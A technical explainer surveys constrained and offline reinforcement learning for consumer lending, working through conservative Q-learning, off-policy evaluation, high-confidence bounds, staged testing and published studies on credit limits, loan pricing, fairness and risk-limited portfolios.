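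The third study shows how a learned risk controller can go wrong. The researchers gave its critic separate feedback on each component of the reward instead of a single total, without changing the overall objective. Drawdown and the *certainty equivalent* (the guaranteed return that an investor would value as highly as the risky one) both got worse. More detailed feedback does not necessarily make such a controller safer, so a lender that copies this layout should keep its hard limits in code that training cannot change.

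## Testing a constrained agent before it handles money

A lender can test a new agent on historical records, then in a simulator, then alongside the current system without carrying out the agent's decisions, and finally on a small number of real accounts. The stages become slower and riskier in that order, so the lender should stop at the first failure. Failing any stage counts heavily against the agent, more than passing counts in its favor, because each stage leaves out something that could cause a breach.

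| Stage | What it can show about a risk limit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Historical records | The likely cost of decisions that the old policy often made | Decisions that the old policy rarely or never made |
| Simulator | Whether the agent keeps the limit under stated assumptions, including a recession | Anything the assumptions get wrong |
| Silent running | How often the agent proposes forbidden actions, and how much credit it would grant today | How customers respond |
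| Capped trial | Real responses and early losses | Rare events and the effects of full-scale use |

### Why an offline agent overrates rare actions

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on records of past decisions without trying new ones. Training cannot harm customers, but it also provides no feedback when the policy is wrong.

Many agents learn a value Q(s, a), the return they expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Training moves this value towards the target

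$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Taking the maximum favours actions whose values are overestimated by chance. Suppose ten possible credit limit increases are each worth €10, but the agent's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of €20. The highest of the ten estimates will average about €41. An agent learning live would choose that increase, earn about €10 and lower its estimate. An offline agent cannot test the increase, so it keeps the €41 estimate, and the formula uses it to calculate the values of earlier decisions. Errors are usually largest for actions with few records, so the agent tends to prefer the increases that the lender knows least about.

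*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the values of actions that are rare in the records. One version chooses Q to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{records}}\,Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big]$$

The squared term is the ordinary training error. The logarithm is close to the highest action value in the state, so the term in brackets grows when the agent rates some action far above those the lender usually took. α sets the strength of this penalty. Suppose the old policy raised the limit on 2% of accounts and the agent currently values raising and keeping a limit equally. The penalty then lowers the value of raising with a gradient of (0.5 − 0.02)α, and only the one record in fifty where the limit was raised moves that value back towards the observed outcomes.

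*PulseRL* (Melo, Martins and colleagues, 2021) compared CQL with an ordinary deep Q-network on records from Acordo Certo, a Brazilian platform for renegotiating debts. The agent decides each day whether to send a debtor a message. By the end of training, the ordinary network's highest value estimates were more than 1,000 times those of CQL, which had stayed roughly constant. The comparison shows how large unchecked estimates can grow, but it doesn't show that CQL's conservative estimates were accurate.

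Losses need their own cautious estimate, one that errs high, because a low estimate of profit does not limit them. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, train two networks for each quantity and use the lower estimate of reward but the higher estimate of hazard. Keeping the agent close to the old policy also does not protect against losses if that policy often broke the limit.

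### The outcomes missing from the records

A lender sees repayments only from people it lent to. This problem, called *selective labels*, affects every test based on historical records.

Suppose a lender approved 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 180 of those borrowers, or 3%, defaulted. The new policy would approve the same people and 1,000 of those the lender rejected. If none of the 1,000 defaulted, the overall default rate would be 2.6%. If all of them did, it would be 16.9%. The records alone cannot narrow that range. A model trained on the 6,000 borrowers will produce a figure for the other 1,000, but the lender turned those people down for reasons that may not appear in its data.

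The lender can fill part of the gap by approving a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise reject. The loss allowance suggested earlier for Bouyamourn and Tolbert's trap could pay for this sample. The lender should record each applicant's probability of selection, because later estimates depend on it.

Many records also come from systems with an *approval gate*, which is a shield or a person who checks proposals in the same way. Miroshnichenko (2026), in *Gated Decoupled Compositional Bandits*, claims that if the gate stays the same, old records are valid for a new agent without statistical correction. The theorem covers gates that leave permitted actions unchanged and replace forbidden ones with permitted ones. Under the theorem, the actions that reach customers through such a gate have the same distribution under the old and new policies.

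A simple case contradicts this. Suppose the gate caps increases at €500. The old policy proposed a €500 increase for 2% of accounts and no change for the rest, while the new one proposes €500 for 60%. Every proposal passes the gate, so the share of accounts receiving an increase rises from 2% to 60%. The proof holds only if, for each final action, both policies give the same total probability to the proposals that lead to it. Miroshnichenko assumes this follows whenever both policies can propose the same actions, but they can still propose those actions at different rates.

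The paper's evidence for the theorem has a similar problem. The paper uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare two distributions in data on short-term rental prices, and presents the p-value of 0.000 as a sign that they match. A p-value that low indicates that they differ. The paper proposes credit as another use but does not test it.

The lender can estimate the average outcome of a given action in a given state without correcting for how often the old policy chose it, as long as the records contain everything relevant that the approver knew. If staff approved increases only for customers who sounded reliable on the phone, and didn't record this, the recorded outcomes will overstate how well a new agent's chosen customers would do.

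A strict gate also leaves few examples of breaches. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies the extreme case, in which the records contain no unsafe examples, and compensates by giving the agent a description of the constraint. A lender in this position cannot estimate from its records what the blocked actions would have cost. It should keep the gate in place when the agent goes live, and separately log the agent's proposal, the gate's decision, the reason and the final action.

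### Reweighting old decisions

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from data collected under an old one. The basic method, *importance weighting*, counts each recorded outcome more heavily if the new policy would choose that action more often:

$$w_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid s_i)},\qquad \hat J_R=\frac1n\sum_i w_i r_i,\qquad \hat J_C=\frac1n\sum_i w_i c_i$$

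The same weights apply to reward and cost, so a lender can estimate profit and losses from one set of records.

Take 5,000 accounts in one risk band. The old policy raised the credit limit on 2% of them, chosen at random, and the new policy would raise 60%. The records contain 100 raised accounts, each with a weight of 0.6/0.02 = 30, and 4,900 unchanged accounts, each with a weight of 0.4/0.98, or about 0.41. Suppose 4 of the raised accounts and 98 of the others defaulted. The estimated default rate under the new policy is

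$$\frac{4\times30+98\times0.41}{5000}\approx3.2\%$$

Four people account for three-quarters of this estimate. If the true default rate after an increase is 4%, a sample of 100 accounts will usually contain between one and eight defaults. The estimate for the 3,000 accounts whose limits the new policy would raise could therefore range from 30 to 240 defaults, although the expected number is 120.

A common remedy is to cap the weights, but this is risky when estimating costs. With a cap of 10, the four defaults would count as 40 instead of 120, and the estimated default rate would fall to 1.6%. Capping also lowers estimates of positive profits, which makes them more cautious, whereas a lower cost estimate is less cautious.

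Weighting cannot correct for an action the old policy never took in a given state. This is common in lending, because a fixed score cut-off gives applicants below it no chance of approval. The weighted sum then leaves out any of those applicants the new policy would approve, so the estimate can miss a large part of the new policy's cost.

Sequences of decisions make the problem worse because the weights multiply. If the new policy gave increases to a random 60% of accounts in each of three months, about 1,080 of the 5,000 would get three increases. Under the old policy, the expected number is 0.04, so the records almost certainly contain no such account. Any that did appear would have a weight of 27,000.

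Melo and colleagues encountered this variance in Acordo Certo's data, where rewards were rare and delayed. They chose between models mainly with the *direct method*, which uses a fitted model to predict the outcome of each action. Its estimates varied less but were biased. *Doubly robust* estimators use importance weights to correct the fitted model's predictions, but they also need records of the actions being evaluated.

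### Requiring an upper bound below the limit

An estimate of 3.2% does not establish that a policy meets a 4% limit. High-confidence methods add a margin for sampling error and release the policy only if the total is within the limit:

$$\hat J_C+t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\le d$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the weighted costs, δ is the accepted probability of error, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For 5,000 accounts and a δ of 5%, t is about 1.645. In the example, s is 0.85 and the margin is 2.0 percentage points, so the upper bound is 5.2% and the lender should not release the policy. If the lender had used the new policy on all 5,000 accounts and observed the same 3.2%, the bound would have been 3.6% and the policy would have passed.

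Researchers have applied this idea outside lending. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses a t-test to bound a language model's safety cost and returns no model if the bound is too high. *SNPL* (2025) keeps the existing policy unless a new one passes the test on every outcome the user wants to protect. *Hi-CoLA* (2026), which covers bus operations, compares a lower bound on performance with a baseline.

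The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The old probabilities are known and positive.** A lender whose committee chose the 2% by judgement has to estimate them.
- **The future resembles the records.** The language-model method assumes the same mix of inputs in training and use. *InvEvolve* (2026), on inventory control, raises the pass mark to allow for differences between historical replay and live use, but the user has to decide how large those differences could be.
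- **The outcomes are independent and complete.** Loans that are too recent to have defaulted will make the cost look low.
- **The test data played no part in choosing the policy.** If a lender runs independent 5% tests on twenty policies that are all just over the limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) checks the limit on held-out data, while *SNPL* corrects the bounds for reuse of the same data.
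- **The sample is large enough for the formula.** The t-test assumes that the average is roughly normal, which is doubtful when it depends on a few heavily weighted defaults.

The sample in the example is too small. Suppose the limit is 3%, so a policy with a true default rate of 3.2% should fail. If only one of the 100 raised accounts defaults, the upper bound is 2.4% and the policy passes. If none defaults, the bound is 0.9% and it also passes. About 9% of samples contain one default or none, so the test wrongly passes this policy at nearly twice the nominal 5% error rate.

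A bound that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution can be useless with such large weights. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound of this kind, gives a margin of 52 percentage points here. Because there are only two actions, the lender can get a tighter result by using an exact binomial bound for the raised accounts alone. Four defaults in 100 are consistent with a true rate of up to 8.9%, so the records provide little information about increases.

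### Silent running and a capped trial

In silent running, the agent receives live data and logs what it would decide, while the current system makes the actual decisions. This tests legal bans and capacity limits well because the lender can count prohibited proposals without waiting for anyone to default. It can also show whether the agent behaves as it did on old data. Melo and colleagues found that their agents' daily notification rates differed substantially between live use and validation data. Silent running could have revealed at least part of that gap before anyone received a message.

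The test becomes less realistic over time. If the agent proposes a credit limit increase in January and the current system keeps the old limit, the agent may propose the same increase again in February. Over a year, repeated monthly proposals for 500 accounts can be counted as 6,000 increases.

Only a live trial shows how customers respond. The lender could give 500 randomly chosen accounts a €400 increase and leave 500 similar accounts unchanged. This adds at most €200,000 of exposure. If every customer defaulted and the loss given default were 60%, the lender would lose €120,000 of it. But the trial would probably miss a rise in the default rate from 4% to 5%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 6,700 accounts in each group. A small, cheap trial can usually detect a doubling of the default rate, but not a smaller rise that would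 slowly use up the loss budget. Melo and colleagues began their live comparison with about 8,000 users per model.

### Why a clean record takes 25 years

Suppose the lender wants to show that its portfolio breaches a monthly loss limit in less than 1% of months. If the true breach rate is p and months are independent, the chance of n months without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the lender needs

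$$0.99^{n}\le0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx298.1$$

That is 299 months without a breach, or about 25 years. If one breach occurs, the requirement rises to 473 months, or 39 years. One clean year rules out only monthly breach rates above 22%, and three clean years only those above 8%.

Real months are not independent either, because a recession affects many in a row. Twenty-five years might contain only one or two severe downturns.

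As with the tail limits discussed earlier, testing on thousands of accounts does not make up for having few years of data, because the accounts are all exposed to the same economy. Suppose each borrower has a 2% chance of default in an ordinary year and a 10% chance in a recession, which happens in one year out of twenty. If the limit is a 5% default rate per year, a large portfolio stays within it in every ordinary year and breaches it in every recession. In an ordinary year, the default rate among ten thousand accounts will usually be within 0.3 percentage points of 2%, but a tester cannot estimate the 10% recession rate from that year's data.

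Statisticians describe this loss of information with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults. In this example the long-run default rate is 2.4% and ρ is about 0.013. For estimating the long-run rate, 10,000 accounts observed for one year are therefore worth about 76 independent ones, and 100,000 accounts are worth 77.

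Lenders will not wait 25 years, so they cannot establish a low breach rate by observation alone. They can cap exposure at a level where they could afford a breach, and they can test the agent against recession scenarios they have defined in advance.

### What offline methods achieved in 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually compare safe offline methods on the Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), which *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as 38 tasks in robot control, navigation and driving. The agents learn from fixed records, but researchers measure their safety violations by running them in the simulator that produced those records. This procedure tests offline learning more than offline evaluation, and a lender has no equally accurate simulator of its customers in which to run an agent.

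Keswani and colleagues compared their own method, FOCAL, with earlier ones on 26 of these tasks. For each recorded state, FOCAL estimates whether the agent can still avoid all future violations. Training pushes the agent towards higher reward if it can, and towards smaller violations if it can't. In use, the agent generates several possible actions and discards those it predicts will lead to a violation.

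The table shows the number of tasks on which average cost exceeded the limit. The returns are averages over all 26 tasks, on a scale where 0 is the worst episode in a task's records and 1 is the best.

| Method | How it handles cost | Tasks over the limit | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian | Learns a multiplier on cost | 25 | 0.60 |
| COptiDICE | Reweights recorded behaviour to meet an average limit | 24 | 0.50 |
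| CDT | Gives a sequence model a target cost | 16 | 0.49 |
| CPQ | Penalises unsafe and unfamiliar actions | 14 | 0.09 |
| LSPC | Imitates the recorded actions it rates highest | 11 | 0.51 |
| FISOR | Separates states that can still stay safe from those that can't | 0 | 0.36 |
| FOCAL | Same separation, with a faster action generator | 0 | 0.46 |

The method with the highest return broke the limit on all but one task, which a ranking by return alone would not show.

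The zeros for FISOR and FOCAL refer to averages over three training runs with 20 test episodes each, the same protocol as in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). On one task with a simulated car, FOCAL's average cost was 0.65 of the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across the three runs. Costs cannot be negative, so one run must have averaged nearly twice the limit and the other two almost zero. Twenty episodes are also too few to measure rare breaches, since even 20 without a breach would rule out only breach rates above 14%.

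*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) reports similar trouble with the older methods. On 15 DSRL tasks, CDT, CPQ and COptiDICE kept average cost within budget on only five, four and two tasks respectively. Setting a lower cost target for CDT often made no difference. On one navigation task with a budget of 25, its cost was 37.8 when the target was 25 and 40.9 when the target was 5. Haroon and Fleming explain that a lower target cannot produce behaviour that the records never contained. A lender whose past policies all lost more than 3% could have the same problem when it sets an agent a loss target of 2%.

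One method scores whole episodes for safety, keeps the best ones and trains an agent to imitate them. It sets the cut-off score using 200 yes-or-no labels showing whether an episode exceeded its budget. At the setting used, the method has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of episodes are over budget. When it cannot certify a selection, it uses a cautious one instead and marks it as uncertified.

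The resulting policies kept average cost within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, although the method certified the data on only four. On one of the 12, the average cost over five runs was 17.5 against a budget of 25, but the 95% confidence interval extended to 34.5. Across all 15 tasks, Haroon and Fleming put the chance that an episode goes over budget at no more than 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for an agent that imitates all the records. A lender whose limit applies every year could not accept a breach in one year out of five, even if its average cost stayed within the limit.

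The certificate covers only the training data, so it does not guarantee that the trained policy will stay within budget. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the episodes selected for training exceeded the cost budget of 20, but the agent trained on them had an average cost of 58.9.

A certificate can also mislead when the method rarely issues one. On another task, Haroon and Fleming drew 6,000 simulated sets of labels. Only 25 led to a certificate, and all 25 certificates were wrong. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits the share of all runs that end in a wrong certificate, not the share of issued certificates that are wrong. A lender that repeats a high-confidence test until a policy passes is likely to end up with a false pass of this kind.

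Low cost can also mean that the agent has stopped doing its job. A lending agent, for example, could keep cost at zero by rejecting every loan application. On a drone task, the method reduced cost from 36.5 to zero, but reward fell from 383 to 42.

### What a test report should state

A test report should give the return and cost of every training run, not just the average, and the number of random seeds used. It should identify the worst run and the exact version the lender intends to release. If the team trained ten versions and chose one by its test results, they should disclose this in the report and include a new test of that version on fresh data.

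A test report should show results at several cost limits, because Spoor and colleagues found that the best method changed with the limit. For each limit, it should state how often the cost exceeded the limit and by how much, and whether the count is of months, years or simulated runs. It should report results for credit losses, legal rules and capacity limits separately.

The stress scenarios should combine several changes at once. The earlier customer, who owes €1,000 on a €2,000 limit, has an expected loss of €36. If the probability of default doubles to 8%, loss given default rises from 60% to 75%, and the share of unused credit that counts as exposure rises from 50% to 80%, the expected loss triples to €108. The report should include who chose the scenarios and whether they chose them before seeing the agent's results.

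Finally, the report should compare the agent with a static optimiser that has the same data, actions and limits. In the Advanzia simulation, the conventional optimiser earned more than both learning agents. Comparing only the two agents would not have revealed this.

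## Lending: credit limits, loan approval and pricing

Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to setting credit limits, approving loans and setting interest rates. In the studies of credit limits and pricing, expected losses reduce the agent's reward but are not capped. The loan-approval studies limit unfairness between groups rather than financial risk. The closest tests of a limit on financial risk come from reinsurance and investment portfolios.

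Only one of the lending systems described here was used with customers. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* reports that Bank One, a US bank, adopted the 2003 model by Trench and colleagues, who estimated that it increased annual profit by about 5%, or $75 million.

### Credit limits at Rappi

Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues used records of Rappi card holders in one Latin American country from June to December 2021. They built a simulator from 12,258 customers and trained the agent on 11,101. Rappi had raised almost every limit by the same percentage, so the agent could only choose between that increase and none. For each choice a, the expected profit over the next three months is

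$$3\,i\,\bar B(a)\,(1-PD)\;-\;PD\cdot LGD\cdot\big[B+CCF\,(L(a)-B)\big]$$

Here i is the monthly interest rate, B̄(a) is the predicted average balance, B is the starting balance and L(a) is the limit after the decision. PD, LGD and CCF are the probability of default, the loss given default and the credit conversion factor.

The decision changes B̄ and L but not PD, which the model calculates beforehand. The customer from the first section owes €1,000 on a €2,000 limit. If PD stays at 4%, raising the limit to €2,400 adds €4.80 to the expected loss. If the larger limit pushed PD up to 5%, the increase would add €15, about three times as much, but the reward would not include the difference.

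The simulator also has to predict how a limit increase changes a customer's balance. Its typical error on test data was $132, about half the error from predicting the same average for everyone. That error is larger than the rise in average balances and spending after limit increases, which was less than $47. Some of the error cancels when the simulator compares the same customer with and without an increase. A harder problem is that Rappi had favoured high-value customers, so the records mix the effect of an increase with the habits of the people who received one.

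In the simulator, the agent earned more than seven other policies, including raising every limit, raising limits only for customers with no missed payments, and imitating Rappi's past decisions. The seven did not include the customer-by-customer rule that is optimal for this model, so the comparison does not show that the lender needed reinforcement learning.

The agent raised limits for 19% of customers. The added provisions reached 46% of what raising every limit would have required. If both figures describe the same policy, the agent's increases added about 2.4 times as much in provisions per customer as raising every limit would have. The agent tended to choose customers with low limits and high interest rates, which suggests that it favoured customers more likely than average to default. The 46% resulted from training, and no rule would have stopped the agent at a lower level, such as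 30%.

Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues propose rerunning the policy every three months, with a human analyst making the final decision. They did not test it on live accounts.

### Simulated card accounts at Advanzia

Bousoulas and Grassitelli gave each simulated account an initial limit of €100 to €500, which the agent could raise in monthly steps to a maximum of €10,000. It could not lower a limit, so it could not reduce the credit it had granted to a customer who later became riskier. The reward is expected revenue minus expected loss, which for one account in one month is

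$$L\cdot U\cdot\big[(1-PD)\,APR-PD\,(1-RR)\big]$$

where L is the limit, U is the share of it in use, APR is the interest rate and RR is the share of the debt that the bank recovers after a default.

A separate model supplies PD for each customer and month, whatever limit the agent sets. The limit does affect usage and recovery. With the example settings in the paper, and leaving out a random term in U,

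$$U=0.4\sqrt{\tfrac{L}{10{,}000}}\,\big(1+0.3\,PD^2\big),\qquad RR=1-\frac{\ln(L+1)}{20}$$

Raising a limit from €500 to €10,000 increases the share of the limit in use from about 9% to 40%, so the balance becomes 89 times as large. The loss given default also rises, from 31% to 46%, but this does little to offset the profit from the larger balance. With an interest rate of 20% and a PD of 10%, both for the same period, expected profit rises from about €7 to about €540. At that interest rate, expected profit is highest at the €10,000 maximum for any customer with a PD below about 29%.

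The simulator therefore rewards large increases for most customers, and all three methods made them. The conventional optimiser raised the average limit to €10,000, and the two agents raised it to about €8,800 and €8,400. Real customers may respond differently. In Bord and colleagues' data, the share of the limit in use soon returned to its old level, but in this simulator it stays higher.

Now suppose the higher limit raised the customer's PD from 10% to 20%. Profit at the €10,000 limit would fall to about €275, and the expected loss would double from about €185 to about €373. A lender that used this simulator to check its loss budget could therefore approve a policy that loses twice the budget.

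Bousoulas and Grassitelli recommend keeping the default model separate so that risk staff can check it independently. The lender could still do this while letting the predicted probability of default vary with the credit limit, by giving the default model the proposed limit as an input. It would need evidence on how limits affect default, ideally from a randomised trial. They also conclude that limit-setting matters more than the details of the default model, but their experiment could not test this because all three methods used the same default curves.

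The simulator also calculates rewards from expected losses and uses fixed default curves, so the portfolio never has an unusually bad year. A VaR or CVaR limit would therefore have almost no tail risk to constrain.

The scale of the reward can also hide large losses. One agent, a double deep Q-network, which learns a value for each action, received tanh(profit/2,000) as its reward. A loss of €5,000 would score −0.99 and a loss of €50,000 would score −1.00. The paper reports a correlation of 1.0 between reward and profit, which suggests that the amounts in these runs stayed in the range where the function is nearly linear. If a lender used the same formula on a larger portfolio, its agent might barely distinguish a large monthly loss from a much larger one.

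The choice between the two agents depends on how long the lender plans to use them. The Q-network had the higher 24-month total, but from the twelfth month it earned about €24,000 a month, compared with about €27,000 for the actor-critic agent, which learns a policy and a value estimate together. The optimiser earned about €31,000 a month. In a separate test, the actor-critic's average monthly profit fell from about 600 on its training customers to about 150 (±130) on new ones. When the researchers repeated the test on five different groups of customers, the median profits were between 320 and 520.

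Nothing went live, and no version had a loss limit. Bousoulas and Grassitelli list Lagrangian limits on budget, capital and fairness as future work.

### Pricing car loans from old records

*Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* used about 200,000 approved applications to a US online car lender. The agent sets the interest rate for each applicant. Its reward is the probability that the applicant accepts, multiplied by the expected profit on the loan after credit losses. The agent learned through conservative Q-learning, described in the previous section.

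The researchers could not offer the new rates to real applicants, so they used statistical models to predict who would accept them. They compared the agent with the lender's old rates and with a conventional price optimiser.

| Policy | Change in expected profit, main model | Range across models | Average change in rates, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | +21% | +5% to +24% | Under 15% |
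| Price optimiser | +34% | −7% to +34% | 24% |

Estimates from the main model are biased towards the optimiser, because the optimiser chose its rates using a model of the same type. Averaged over all the models, the two gains were almost the same, at 13.0% for the agent and 12.6% for the optimiser. The agent's main advantage was that its estimated profit depended less on which model was right. It also stayed closer to the old rates. Without the conservative penalty, the agent failed to learn an effective policy.

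They also generated five artificial sets of customer responses, for which they could calculate the best possible profit. The agent earned between 84% and 92% of that profit. When the optimiser's assumptions about demand were exactly right, it earned 99.8%, compared with 90.7% for the agent. It fell slightly behind the agent when demand was more complicated.

As in the card studies, the probability of default comes from the applicant's credit score and is not affected by the decision. According to the paper, real prices can affect it through *adverse selection*. Riskier borrowers may be less sensitive to price, so a higher rate can drive away the safer ones. The agent lowered the average rate from 6.8% to 5.9%, so this effect might have helped the lender here.

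But lower rates also mean more loans. Suppose the lender makes 1,000 offers of $20,000 each, with a 3% probability of default and a 50% loss given default. The expected loss is $300 per accepted loan. If acceptance rises from 20% to 30%, the total expected loss rises from $60,000 to $90,000, although it remains 1.5% of the amount lent. The new policy would meet a 2% limit on the loss rate but exceed a fixed loss budget of $70,000. The study leaves capital requirements and limits on portfolio risk to future work.

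The study also does not test whether planning ahead helps, because each step is a new application and the evaluation does not model how one price affects later applications.

### Loan approval under fairness limits

The loan-approval studies do use constraints. For example, *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) makes fairness to applicants a constraint but includes risk only as a term in the bank's reward.

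*Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) simulates a bank that approves or rejects applicants from two groups. Each applicant has a credit score from 1 to 7, and one group starts with lower scores on average. The reward is the change in the bank's cash. The fairness measure Δ is the gap between the groups' *true positive rates*, meaning the bank's approval rates among applicants who would repay.

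Their method changes the *advantage* A, the training signal that measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state:

$$A'=\beta_0A+\beta_1\min(0,\,\omega-\Delta_t)+\beta_2\min(0,\,\Delta_t-\Delta_{t+1})$$

Here ω is the tolerated gap, and the last term applies only when Δ_t exceeds ω. If ω is 0.05 and the gap grows from 0.12 to 0.15, the two penalties are 0.07β₁ and 0.03β₂.

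The first penalty is the same for every action in a given state, so it cancels out on average in an ordinary policy-gradient update. Apart from side effects of the PPO algorithm used for training, only the second penalty influences which action the agent learns to prefer. Both penalties have fixed weights, so the method discourages a large gap but doesn't guarantee that it stays below ω.

Across ten trials by Yu and colleagues, their agent earned more than a rule that equalises true positive rates at every step, even though that rule had access to the true repayment probabilities. The rule was the fairest policy, and the agent's fairness was competitive. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), described earlier, was also among the fairest but made no profit. A bank can close the gap between two groups' true positive rates by approving nobody, because both rates are then zero. A report on a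 fairness limit should therefore include the number of loans.

Equal treatment at each step can also make groups less equal over time, as *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) points out. Suppose repaying a loan adds 5 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes away 10. An applicant with a 60% chance of repaying who gets the loan loses one point on average. If the bank lowers its cut-off for the disadvantaged group to equalise the rates today, it may approve many such applicants and reduce the group's average score.

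*Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested fairness at each step and over the long term in a lending simulator. Adding conventional fairness constraints to a long-term objective did not necessarily produce long-term fairness, and pursuing only long-term fairness did not guarantee fairness at each step. The proposed agent therefore handles the two separately. It reverses an approval or rejection when the opposite decision would be fairer at that step and its confidence in the original decision is low.

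Selective labels also make the gap hard to measure. If a lender counted only approved applicants, it would have approved every known good borrower, so both true positive rates would be 100% and the gap would always appear to be zero.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines this problem in a simulator. Fairness-aware agents behaved like ordinary PPO agents because they could not address unfairness in the whole population. The paper's method, SELLF, was as fair as a baseline given the missing outcomes, and earned more. However, this required tuning one of SELLF's settings, and a lender could not check that tuning against the true fairness gap.

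None of these results shows whether an agent can stay within a loss budget. In Yu and colleagues' simulator, profit rose roughly with the number of loans, and nothing limited the total amount at risk.

### Reinsurance quotes with legal rules and tail risk

Reinsurance companies insure other insurers against large losses. In *ClauseLens*, Dong and Finlay (2025) trained an agent to propose terms for these contracts, including the share of losses that the reinsurer covers. They simulated losses with a random process based on historical US hurricane data.

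For each request, the system searches a collection of 6,600 legal and contractual clauses, 900 of which the researchers wrote to imitate companies' internal rules. It masks any quote that the retrieved clauses forbid. Lagrange multipliers penalise the expected rate of each kind of breach, including breaches of capital rules. The agent maximises CVaR by training on the worst 10% of episodes, so CVaR is an objective rather than a limit, although the researchers call the method "CVaR-constrained".

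The table shows the results. CVaR here is the average return in the worst 10% of episodes, so a higher figure is better.

| Version | Average return | CVaR | Quotes in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 4.7 | −8.4 | 17.2% |
| Agent without clauses | 5.3 | −6.8 | 9.4% |
| Agent with clauses | 5.2 | −5.1 | 5.7% |
| Agent with clauses and written explanations | 5.1 | −4.9 | 4.6% |

The clauses reduced breaches and tail losses and lowered average return only slightly. But only the last version met the 5% target, and the explanations are unlikely to be the reason, because they are written from the retrieved clauses by a separate module that Dong and Finlay did not change during training. The fall from 5.7% to 4.6% may reflect differences between training runs.

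The result is also too close to the target to pass the kind of test described in the previous section. If the 4.6% comes from the 5,000 test cases that Dong and Finlay used for returns, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 5.1%.

Some breaches still occurred despite the masks because the system has to find and interpret the right clauses. It retrieved 91.1% of the relevant clauses. In a manual review, 70% of the remaining breaches involved clauses that overlapped or applied only in part. A consumer lender should therefore write legal bans directly into its shield rather than rely on a search to find them.

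The simulator also leaves out much of what makes consumer lending difficult. A larger loan or a higher interest rate may make a borrower more likely to default, whereas a reinsurance quote does not affect the chance of a hurricane. Each request is a separate episode, so a quote has no effect on later requests. Dong and Finlay list as a limitation that insurers do not change their behaviour in response to the agent.

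### A portfolio with a VaR limit

In *Augmented Lagrangian Risk-constrained Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization (Student Abstract)*, Enkhsaikhan and Jo (2025) tested an agent that divides a portfolio among several assets and must keep the portfolio's value at risk (VaR) below a limit set by the investor. The agent's reward is the change in the portfolio's value minus a 0.25% trading fee.

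A network predicts the value at risk (VaR) of each proposed portfolio, and an augmented Lagrangian penalises any excess over the limit. The excess is zero when the portfolio complies and is never negative, so the multiplier can rise but not fall.

| Agent | Annual return | Violations | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, maximising return | 40.3% | 154 | 0.285 |
| PPO, maximising the Sharpe ratio | 26.6% | 187 | 0.223 |
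| TRPO, maximising the Sharpe ratio | 26.8% | 93 | 0.389 |
| Bayesian policy gradient | 33.0% | 28 | 0.338 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 35.7% | 0 | 0.337 |

The new agent extends DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, so those two rows give the clearest comparison. With the limit, the new agent earned 4.6 percentage points less a year than DDPG and never violated it. TRPO, a relative of PPO, had a better Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to its variability, but violated the limit 93 times.

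DDPG, PPO and TRPO were not trained to respect the VaR limit, so their violations do not show that the augmented Lagrangian works better than an ordinary one. When Enkhsaikhan and Jo removed the multiplier from their method, performance fell to 96% of the full version's. It fell to 94% without the squared penalty and 89% without either. They do not report violations for these reduced versions, so it is unclear which part kept the full version's violations at zero.

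The result of zero violations is also hard to interpret because the two-page paper omits details, including the VaR limit, its confidence level and the length of the test. If the test had 1,000 independent steps, zero violations would rule out a violation rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The paper counts a violation only when the estimated VaR exceeds the limit, so a large loss would not count if the estimate beforehand had been within the limit.

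An investor also avoids the selective labels problem, because past prices show the return on every asset, including those the investor did not buy. An investor can usually sell an asset the next day, and a small purchase barely moves its price. A lender cannot immediately recover money that a customer has spent, and its own decision may change the customer's chance of repaying.

### Which studies tested a loss limit

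| Study | Limit or target during training | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues | None | Profit, with the resulting provisions |
| Bousoulas and Grassitelli | None | Profit, with the resulting losses |
| *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* | None | Expected profit |
| Yu and colleagues | Target for the fairness gap | Profit and fairness |
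| Dong and Finlay | Limit on the rate of rule breaches | Returns, tail losses and breaches |
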